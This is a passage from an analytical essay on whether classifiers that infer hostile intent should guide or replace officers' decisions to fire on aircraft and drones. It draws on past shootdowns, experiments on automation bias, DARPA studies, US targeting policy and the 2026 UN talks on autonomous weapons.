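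The cases can't show whether people or machines make more mistakes overall, because inquiries investigate shootdowns and not encounters in which a crew correctly held fire. They also concentrate on one kind of error, firing on an aircraft that posed no threat. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the US frigate Stark by mistake, and the United States then revised its rules of engagement to emphasise that commanders didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing. In effect, this lowered the probability of hostility at which a captain should fire. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the influences on the captain of the Vincennes. Engineers who adjusted a classifier only to prevent shootdowns like the one by the Vincennes could make it more likely to miss a real attack like the one on the Stark.

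### What the investigators wanted to change

The investigators mostly recommended changes to equipment and training, and ways to make harmless aircraft easier to recognise. Fogarty wanted altitude to appear on the Vincennes's large display and the IFF indicator to follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners. The Defense Science Board called for working IFF, more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy introduced 15 training initiatives as well as the software corrections.

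None of these measures was meant to improve judgments of an opponent's intent. Fogarty doubted that anyone could judge it reliably, and he drafted a message to Iran stating that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". Under the draft, American ships would consider aircraft crossing the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet, except for small aircraft and helicopters that announced their intentions by radio. Crist rejected the direct message because officials were already pursuing the matter through the international civil aviation authorities.

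Such rules give harmless aircraft a way to behave differently from attackers. An attacker can imitate some of that behaviour, and Crowe pointed out that one might prefer to fly in a civilian air corridor if it confused his target. A minimum altitude is probably harder to exploit. An attacker could cross the Gulf at 25,000 feet, but he would usually have to descend to use bombs or short-range missiles, and the crew of a ship that displayed altitude correctly would see the descent.

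## How people judge with and without machine estimates

The Patriot operators accepted a wrong classification from software they had learned to trust. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting output that is better than their own judgement. Experiments have measured both tendencies, though seldom with soldiers.

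### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and university-educated. Participants used wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly.

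In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be correct.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
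| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier rounds, modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

(The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of changing answers, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.)

The last row probably understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could not sway participants whose first answer was already wrong. If participants were right as often as they were during practice, wrong advice swayed about a tenth of the cadets and a third of the members of the public who had first answered correctly.

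Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that the cadets were just as prone to algorithm aversion as the public. But the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so the 45% figure would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count seems to include everyone whose first answer already matched the advice and who kept that answer. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how often either group rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake.

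A cadet who never changed an answer would show no automation bias, so the cadets' lower rate could reflect good judgement, stubbornness, or greater skill at the task. The best evidence of good judgement is that they changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as "extensively tested" as for an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but this couldn't improve their answers because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

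The cadets knew more about AI, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and AI training probably reduced automation bias, but say they can't prove it. Once they accounted for which group a person belonged to, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in having chosen a military career and in taking the test in 2025 rather than 2022. Researchers could isolate the effect of training by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course before or after the experiment.

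### When people cannot check the answer

The public's results come from an earlier experiment with the same task, Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance was highest, at 25%, for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answers less often than those who got none right (18% against more than 25%). The cadets' skill may therefore explain part of their resistance to wrong advice.

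People deferred far more often in a simulation of drone strikes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. In an experiment with 135 participants, people reversed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In another with 423 participants, they reversed it 67% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

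Much of the gap in results between the two tasks probably comes from how much participants could see. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer, while in the drone simulation they had only a fading memory, and their average confidence was about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident to begin with. An officer looking at an estimate of intent is closer to the position of the drone participants, since he can check the shape of a wing but not what a drone's controller wants.

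Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Asking for a first answer is not enough, because their participants had already given one before seeing the advice. None of this shows how trained officers would behave, and the researchers call for tests with military personnel and more realistic tasks.

### Software against a human staff

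Forecasting what an opponent will do is harder than recognising an aircraft. DARPA's RAID programme (2004–2008) compared software's forecasts with those of human staffs. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the programme's first two experiments, which used simulated infantry battles in a city.

The commander had 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles. Five experienced wargamers controlled 20 three-person teams of insurgents. The same commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, advised once by four operations and intelligence experts and once by software. The wargamers did not know which was advising him. Every 15 minutes the game paused, and the commander received a forecast of the enemy's movements over the next half-hour and recommended moves for his own forces.

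The commander scored higher with the software in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. In the second experiment, he averaged 75.5 points with it and 72.3 with the staff. This is weak evidence that the software improved the outcome, since 18 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a quarter of the time. The evidence on forecasting is stronger, because the staff's forecasts of enemy teams' positions were off by about twice as much as the software's on average.

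Neither the software nor the staff was good at detecting deception. Of the nine feints the insurgents attempted, the software identified four and the staff three. The organisers also assigned moods, such as demoralisation, to some insurgent teams, and the wargamers acted them out. This gave the researchers a known correct answer about an opponent's state of mind, which studies of intent usually lack. Software and staff mostly identified the same teams, but the software did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. However, real fighters may not show their moods as clearly as someone asked to act them out.

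Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to a real battle. Both sides always knew the location and strength of every unit. The commanders also had to follow the software's general recommendations, so the experiment could not test whether they would have trusted the software too much or too little.

RAID relied mainly on game-solving methods rather than modern machine learning. It forecast movements by searching through possible moves and countermoves for both sides, somewhat like a chess program. A separate part inferred moods and goals with a Bayesian belief network, which links possible causes to observed behaviour through probabilities. A program that works out which moves would serve the enemy can in principle forecast a move it has never seen, whereas a swarm-tactic classifier can only choose from the tactics in its training data. RAID's success is therefore poor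 evidence that such classifiers would outperform a staff. Its forecasts also took two minutes on average, far too slow for a swarm seconds away.

Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, later reported that the software's estimates were more accurate than the staffs' because people fixed on a pattern they had learned and discounted evidence against it. This caused gross errors when the enemy innovated quickly. Staffs that conferred more often made less accurate estimates, although harder battles may have prompted more discussion. Kott worked at DARPA during the programme, so these are insiders' accounts.

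### The argument from speed

If 40 drones are approaching and the officer on watch has 20 seconds to approve a response, he has half a second for each drone. For comparison, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites research in which people with no time limit took five or six seconds to decide whether two faces matched. At five seconds a drone, checking all 40 would take more than three minutes.

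The officer therefore has to either approve most of the machine's answers without checking them or respond too late. Advocates of automation conclude that his approval delays the response without preventing errors, so the defence would do better without it. The face-matching study supports part of this argument, since its participants relied more on the machine when they had to hurry.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments, which test AI tools for planning, show that software can produce solutions faster than people can review them. In 2025, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Someone reading one program's solutions in the same hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. The programs were about as accurate as people,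 but Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that not all the plans were viable.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes an experiment in which software produced plans in less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best program's plans viable, compared with 48% of the human ones. This seems to suggest that a human reviewer would only make the software's plans worse.

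However, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the experiment's organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, whose contents the human planners often forgot or misremembered. The developers of the best program had converted those documents into a form it could use. The experiment also tested planning from supplied facts, not estimating an opponent's intent.

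A human reviewer can reduce harm even if he is less accurate than the software. Suppose, using invented figures, that software recommends firing at 100 aircraft, ten of which are harmless. A hurried officer stops two of the ten wrongful shots but also rejects five of the 90 correct recommendations, so he introduces more errors than he removes. But if a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, he prevents 18 units of harm and causes five. His lower accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish the argument from speed, which succeeds if he catches no errors, if the delay lets attackers through, or if missing an attacker is the worse mistake.

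Giving hurried people a machine's help does not reliably make them more accurate. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more targets. They were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* found that automatic cues did not improve detection of undersea threats when operators were alert. With the cues, detection did not get worse as operators tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

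### What the person checked in three minutes

At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, soldiers used an AI platform to choose a target for artillery. "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). "We did it in three minutes." A person approved the target and ordered the strike.

Cutting the task to a fortieth or less of its old length did not necessarily cut the approver's time to think by the same proportion. If staff used to spend most of the two or three hours waiting for messages and copying coordinates between systems, the software could have removed that delay without shortening the time for judgement. The two or three hours were also only one officer's estimate of what the task might once have taken.

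CBS News does not describe what the approver examined. He may have looked at the original images, asked when a sensor last detected the target, and checked for civilians nearby, or he may have only read a summary before giving approval. According to military and industry sources, the platform let operators ask questions about the data in plain English through Anthropic's Claude, a large language model. An approver who relied on its answers would also have had to trust that they left out nothing important.

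The number of people involved matters as well as the time taken. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit that used the same system, Maven, and 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Much of the old work was presumably clerical, but each person who handled a target also had a chance to notice that something was wrong with it.

An exercise could measure how well approvers catch false targets. The organisers could secretly plant some, such as a friendly vehicle or a building whose occupants had changed, and count how many the approvers rejected. They could then repeat the test, giving the approvers more time or showing them the original images. A three-minute process that caught as many false targets as the old one would be an improvement.

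### Dividing the work

Commanders can do some of their thinking before an attack begins, contrary to the assumption behind the argument from speed. They can set limits on where, when and against what a machine may act, and decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. This works best when a sensor can directly measure whether a limit applies. A machine needs only an altitude reading to follow "engage nothing above 25,000 feet", but to follow "engage only aircraft with hostile intent" it must make the inference that the limit is meant to control.

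Limits can also become outdated. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to use a system only for well-defined tasks and to watch for changes in context that make it unreliable. It recommends extra scrutiny for predictions of human behaviour because more data cannot remove all uncertainty about an opponent's next move, as in rock, paper, scissors. Somebody therefore has to notice when the assumptions behind a limit no longer hold, and have the authority to suspend the system.

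Letting the machine manoeuvre while a person decides whether to fire is more promising for swarm defence. Soldiers in Morocco tried a similar arrangement with the ULTRA, a ground vehicle that drives itself to a chosen place while a remote operator controls its machine gun. This arrangement lets a machine act on estimates too uncertain to justify a shot. The machine may also gain time, for example by moving decoys into place while the officer examines the tracks.

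But the manoeuvre can determine the later decision to fire. If the machine has sent its interceptors after the wrong half of a swarm, the officer may have no good shot left. The distinction between manoeuvring and firing disappears when an interceptor works by ramming its target, because steering it into a drone is the attack. Leaving the decision to fire to a person also depends on restraint, because it would be technically possible to automate the ULTRA's gun too, a company representative told CBS News.

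Designers can instead improve the display by showing the officer the competing explanations and how likely each one is. The cadets' response to the adviser's description suggests that trained people will use information about reliability. But overstated confidence will mislead a careful officer because he pays attention to the number. Reading several explanations also takes time. "Probably coordinated, 60%", shown with a manoeuvre that works whether or not that is correct, is more useful to an officer with four seconds left than a ranked list of explanations.

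The officer also needs to know what the software has left out. A member of the DASH team, quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, distinguished between helping to create a decision and overseeing a computer that makes and prioritises all the recommendations. An overseer can reject a bad option but may never learn that the software discarded a better one.

Requiring a second source before firing would catch some errors but would cause delay. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives an example of how this check can fail. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers during a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but it hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

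Ramos had three sources, but they may not have been independent. The intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect the enemy, and the snipers and machine-gunners may have interpreted the same movement with that in mind. A two-source rule should therefore require sources that can fail separately, as a radar and a transponder usually can.

### A soldier's case for human judgement, and the case against

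Ramos nonetheless concludes that people should keep the decision to kill. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers use context and social cues to tell these apart, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns, and he thinks more data and computing power won't remove this limit. He does not object to machine help, and thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome in 2009.

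Ramos's argument is strongest where a person knows something that the machine's input omits, such as that children always play beside a particular road. It is weaker for the engagements that the swarm classifiers address, because an officer watching ten dots on a radar screen has few social cues to use. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks targets are easier to distinguish. He is probably too optimistic about distinguishing targets in the air, since the Vincennes shot down an airliner on a published route.

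He also makes an argument about responsibility. After the mistake, he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. A machine can't do this, and an officer can't honestly claim a decision as his own if he approved it in half a second with no way to check it. Keeping a person in the process preserves responsibility only if that person has enough time and information to refuse.

The strongest argument against relying on human judgement is that people often misjudge a situation even when they have the necessary information. Kott and colleagues also describe MDC2, another DARPA programme, in which American soldiers commanded simulated battles with plentiful sensor data. Commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. They dismissed or misread correct reports and overestimated how much they knew, perhaps because the advanced displays gave them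 a false sense of security. Discussion did not reliably help. In one experiment, three of seven episodes of collaboration improved the commander's understanding, two distracted him and two reinforced a wrong interpretation.

Together with the RAID results, this is good evidence against treating an officer's approval as a safeguard in itself. It is weaker evidence for replacing him with a trained classifier, which can have the same main fault. The staffs in RAID mistakenly applied a familiar pattern to an enemy who had stopped following it, and a network trained on four tactics will do the same to a swarm that uses a fifth. The officer might notice that something is strange if he has another source of information and time to look at it.

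## What law and military policy require

The law of armed conflict and American policy both limit what a commander may do based on an estimate, but neither sets a minimum accuracy for a classifier. The limits are much stricter for firing at an aircraft with people aboard than for moving a decoy. Governments have been discussing special rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 they again put off deciding whether those rules will be binding.

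### Hostile act and hostile intent

An American commander may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 Standing Rules of Engagement define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of these. Both terms also cover using or threatening force to stop American forces from carrying out their mission.

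Hostile intent is narrower than what an opponent is trying to achieve. If a drone is photographing a base for an attack next week, its controller is certainly hostile, but the drone may not threaten imminent force. A pilot who flies an attack run as a bluff may still demonstrate hostile intent, because the commander has to judge by the facts available to the commander at the time. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, so the commander also has some discretion about timing.

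None of the systems described earlier estimates hostile intent in this legal sense. The destination-tracking method of Liang and colleagues comes closest, since whether a drone is probably heading for his ship is part of what a commander needs to know.

Hostile intent matters much less in open war. Once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American forces may attack its members as soon as they identify them. An officer therefore needs an estimate of intent mostly in a crisis, or near a war that the United States is not fighting. Harmless aircraft are common in those situations, so even if a classifier is accurate, most of its alarms will be false.

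In February 2026, an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone near the USS Abraham Lincoln. The US military called the drone's intent "unclear", and the strength of the case for self-defence depends on what it meant by "intent". Officers who didn't know what the drone's controller wanted could still have concluded that its approach threatened imminent force. The case is much weaker if they couldn't tell whether the drone was about to attack.

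### Distinction, precautions and doubt

In armed conflict, commanders must also distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that these rules already apply to autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out in detail.

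Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A purpose-built attack drone qualifies by its nature, whatever its controller intends. A commercial quadcopter qualifies only through its use or its purpose. Lawyers generally interpret purpose as intended future use, which someone has to infer from behaviour or intelligence.

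Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Many governments interpret "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, so how much verification is required depends partly on the time available.

The duty to verify could count for or against using a classifier. An officer who fires based on its output without checking a working transponder display has probably not done everything feasible to verify the target. But a commander who ignores an available classifier that reliably distinguishes airliners from fighters may also have failed in this duty.

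Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An airliner surely belongs in this group, but a quadcopter model that both soldiers and photographers fly may not. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumptions apply only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that they don't override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

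The presumption of civilian status limits the calculation of expected losses described earlier. By that calculation, an officer who considers a missed attacker nine times as bad as a wrongful shot should fire at any aircraft with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. He would fire at one that was 85% likely to be harmless, which is hard to reconcile with any reasonable reading of the presumption. The law therefore seems to require some minimum probability that the aircraft is hostile, however bad a missed attacker would be, but the Protocol doesn't give a number.

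The Protocol doesn't fully apply to every case in which a crew misreads an aircraft. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although it accepts many of the same duties as customary law. In 2023, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to include a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Protocol's detailed rules on attacks also mainly protect civilians on land. For fighting at sea and in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", a slightly weaker standard, and older law also protects civil airliners.

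### Three uses of one estimate

Suppose a classifier estimates a 70% probability that an approaching object is attacking. The law treats this estimate very differently depending on how the defender uses it.

| Use of the estimate | Is it an attack in law? | Who suffers most from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an unarmed defender | No | The defender |
| Firing at an uncrewed drone | Yes | The drone's owner, and anyone hit by debris |
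| Firing at a crewed aircraft | Yes | Everyone aboard |

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Moving a decoy is not an act of violence, so the rules on verifying targets don't apply. The defender must still take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, for example by not luring a swarm away from his ship and over a fishing village. Within that limit, he may act on an inference held with 70% confidence, or even 55%, if he expects doing so to reduce his losses of craft.

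Firing at the drone is an attack even though nobody is aboard. In war, the officer may not need the 70% estimate, because recognising the drone as a military type is enough to establish that it is a lawful target. In a crisis, he does need to judge hostile intent, and a mistake could destroy a hobbyist's property or provoke another government. He also has to consider where debris and missed shots will land. An intent classifier provides no information about the people below, who may be in more danger than anyone connected with the drone.

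If a crewed aircraft is estimated to be 70% likely to be hostile, firing on it carries a 30% chance of killing people who posed no threat, possibly hundreds if it is an airliner. Before firing, the officer should quickly check everything that time allows, such as the transponder code, the altitude and the airline timetable. Any remaining doubt counts in the aircraft's favour.

The Protocol requires states to review new weapons before adopting them. A review of this classifier would have to specify what its output controls, so a lawyer can't approve it once for every use.

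### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons comes mainly from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its best-known rule is that weapons must be designed to allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The rule doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and the directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

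The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't restrict using an intent estimate to move an unarmed decoy. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or mass attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they engage only "materiel" targets, which broadly means equipment. Another covers weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. A supervised system that shot down attacking drones around a warship would probably avoid the senior review, although it would still need testing and a legal review. The directive relies on a Pentagon dictionary to define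 "materiel" and doesn't specify whether an aircraft with people aboard counts. This omission matters because the Vincennes and Patriot cases both involved mistaken attacks on aircraft with people aboard.

The testing rules are more demanding. Tests must provide enough confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practical countermeasures. The experiments with swarm-tactic networks fall far short of this standard because the simulated attackers never tried to deceive the classifier. That is reasonable for early research, but a developer who wanted to connect such a network to a weapon would need much harder tests, including some with disguised attackers.

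Opponents also change their behaviour after a weapon has been tested. If the military now expects substantially different countermeasures, a weapon that senior officials approved earlier may need a new review. Developers must show that they can quickly reprogram the AI with new data, and then test the changes. These are sensible precautions against distribution shift, but an opponent who can change his drones' behaviour within weeks may do so faster than officials can review the military's response.

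The directive also allows for some mistakes. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not require avoiding all risk by never firing, so somebody must still decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

### The changes of 2026

According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon approved its April 2026 targeting doctrine without an announcement, and the doctrine foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring only in a chapter on the future. If those actions included firing at targets the AI had selected, the system would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which is consistent with the doctrine because the official was describing the present.

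The doctrine also says that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that the military must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. It suggests that AI could corroborate a target by comparing information from several platforms, which would help with the duty to verify, provided the platforms don't all depend on the same mistaken report.

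On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders faster adoption of military AI. The AP reported that the memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the company's AI in any way it considered lawful.

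The memorandum requires an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. It also calls for "robust" AI, which it defines as AI that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. This is a high standard for intent classifiers, because models' stated probabilities became much less reliable in the studies of distribution shift.

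The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced the new directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version is the latest whose contents are public.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use autonomous weapons more widely. On September 30, Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

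Congress may write some of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee added in June to its draft of the annual defence act. They would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more concrete. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The committee also encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

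One provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a repository could be especially valuable for intent inference, because inquiries into shootdowns leave out encounters in which a crew nearly fired but held back. Records of those encounters would help researchers estimate how often people and machines make mistakes.

The committee also wants the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A strict testing rule will achieve little if the office lacks the staff to enforce it. These provisions are not yet law, and in October it was still unclear whether a related section of the draft, on the new command, would stay in the final act.

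### Whether decision support escapes the weapons rules

The directive doesn't cover every use of a classifier, but it can apply even when a person decides what to engage. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank those the operator has selected, provided the operator decides what to engage. Software that does this as part of a weapon system must meet the directive's rules on testing and displays, but it doesn't need the senior review. A separate intelligence program that sends the same estimate to a headquarters may not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply.

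An officer may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft, but not a general class. Ten drones approaching from the north-east would presumably count as a specific group, but "anything the classifier labels hostile" is a general class because nobody has chosen its members. A weapon that attacked anything labelled hostile without further approval would be autonomous, even if an officer had approved the label beforehand.

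Just Security shows that the boundary can become unclear during an attack. In its example, a commander sends drones against a particular tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. It is then uncertain whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Defenders would face the same problem if a swarm split up and three new drones joined it. An interceptor that pursued the new drones would be attacking targets the officer had never seen.

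CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that directs weapons as well as the drones and missiles. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a gap, because a program that assigns 50 interceptors makes more important decisions than any single interceptor does.

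The definition CSIS proposes would not make a classifier that only advises an officer an autonomous weapon, however often he accepted its advice, so CSIS is wrong that it would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Counting all such advice as a weapon could bring maps and weather forecasts under the directive. A better rule might depend on whether the officer has the time and information to reject the advice, since the experiments on human reliance suggest that approval alone is a weak safeguard.

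Even if the directive does not cover decision support, the law of armed conflict applies to the attack that follows. A commander who relies on a classifier's advice to attack has the same duty to verify the target as one who acts on a lookout's report.

### The Geneva mandate

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

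In 2023, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of governmental experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript of their chair's later remarks to delegates. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons.

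The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Under this wording, a classifier connected directly to an interceptor would be part of such a weapon, but one connected only to an officer's screen would not, because the combination could not engage a target without the officer. The final wording may differ.

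The treaty's review conference began on November 16 and ended early on November 21. The new mandate asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Anews reports that the experts have two years and will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The conference president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

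The mandate goes modestly further than the 2023 one, because the experts now have to produce an instrument instead of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The talks are unlikely to change what any country is allowed to do with an estimate of intent until at least 2028.

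### What governments and the Red Cross want

The United States wants a non-binding instrument, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) adds that Washington largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law. National rules can be more specific than a treaty and easier to update, which helps when opponents change their tactics quickly. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV attributes the position instead to leading developers, such as the United States and Russia, wanting fewer restrictions. For intent inference, the American position would leave Directive 3000.09 or its replacement as the main special restriction on American forces, while other countries could adopt much looser rules.

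Russia considers it premature to develop restrictions or bans, its foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks but said the American delegates had sought consensus. If Russia's view prevailed, only the general law of armed conflict would limit a weapon that fired on its own estimate of intent. Rules based on today's classifiers might fit later ones badly, which is one reason to wait. But the duties to distinguish and verify don't depend on how a classifier works, so governments could require human control over firing without knowing what future networks will look like.

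Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Supporters argue that autonomous weapons raise new problems of control and accountability, and that technology is developing faster than diplomacy. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. However, just over 70 were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. A treaty using the draft's definition would restrict weapons that fire on an inferred intent without a person's approval, but would probably not restrict classifiers that only advise an officer.

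The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users can't predict, with restrictions on the rest. It argues that people should keep control over the use of force and never hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

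This position would have the largest consequences for intent inference. A network that must give every swarm one of four labels will behave unpredictably when a swarm uses a fifth tactic, so a weapon that fired on its output might fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons. It is less clear whether the ban on targeting people would protect an aircraft's crew, because the weapon would be aimed at the aircraft. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "by design or in practice", a wording that would probably cover more of these cases.

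In its 2021 position, the ICRC also suggested limiting the autonomous weapons it would not ban to targets that are military by nature. A machine under that limit would have to identify an object without needing to infer its controller's intent. The limit would make little difference to a ship's crew facing purpose-built attack drones, because the type of drone would be enough to justify firing. If the approaching object were a light aircraft or a commercial quadcopter, the machine could still warn the crew and move the decoys, but a person would have to decide whether to fire.
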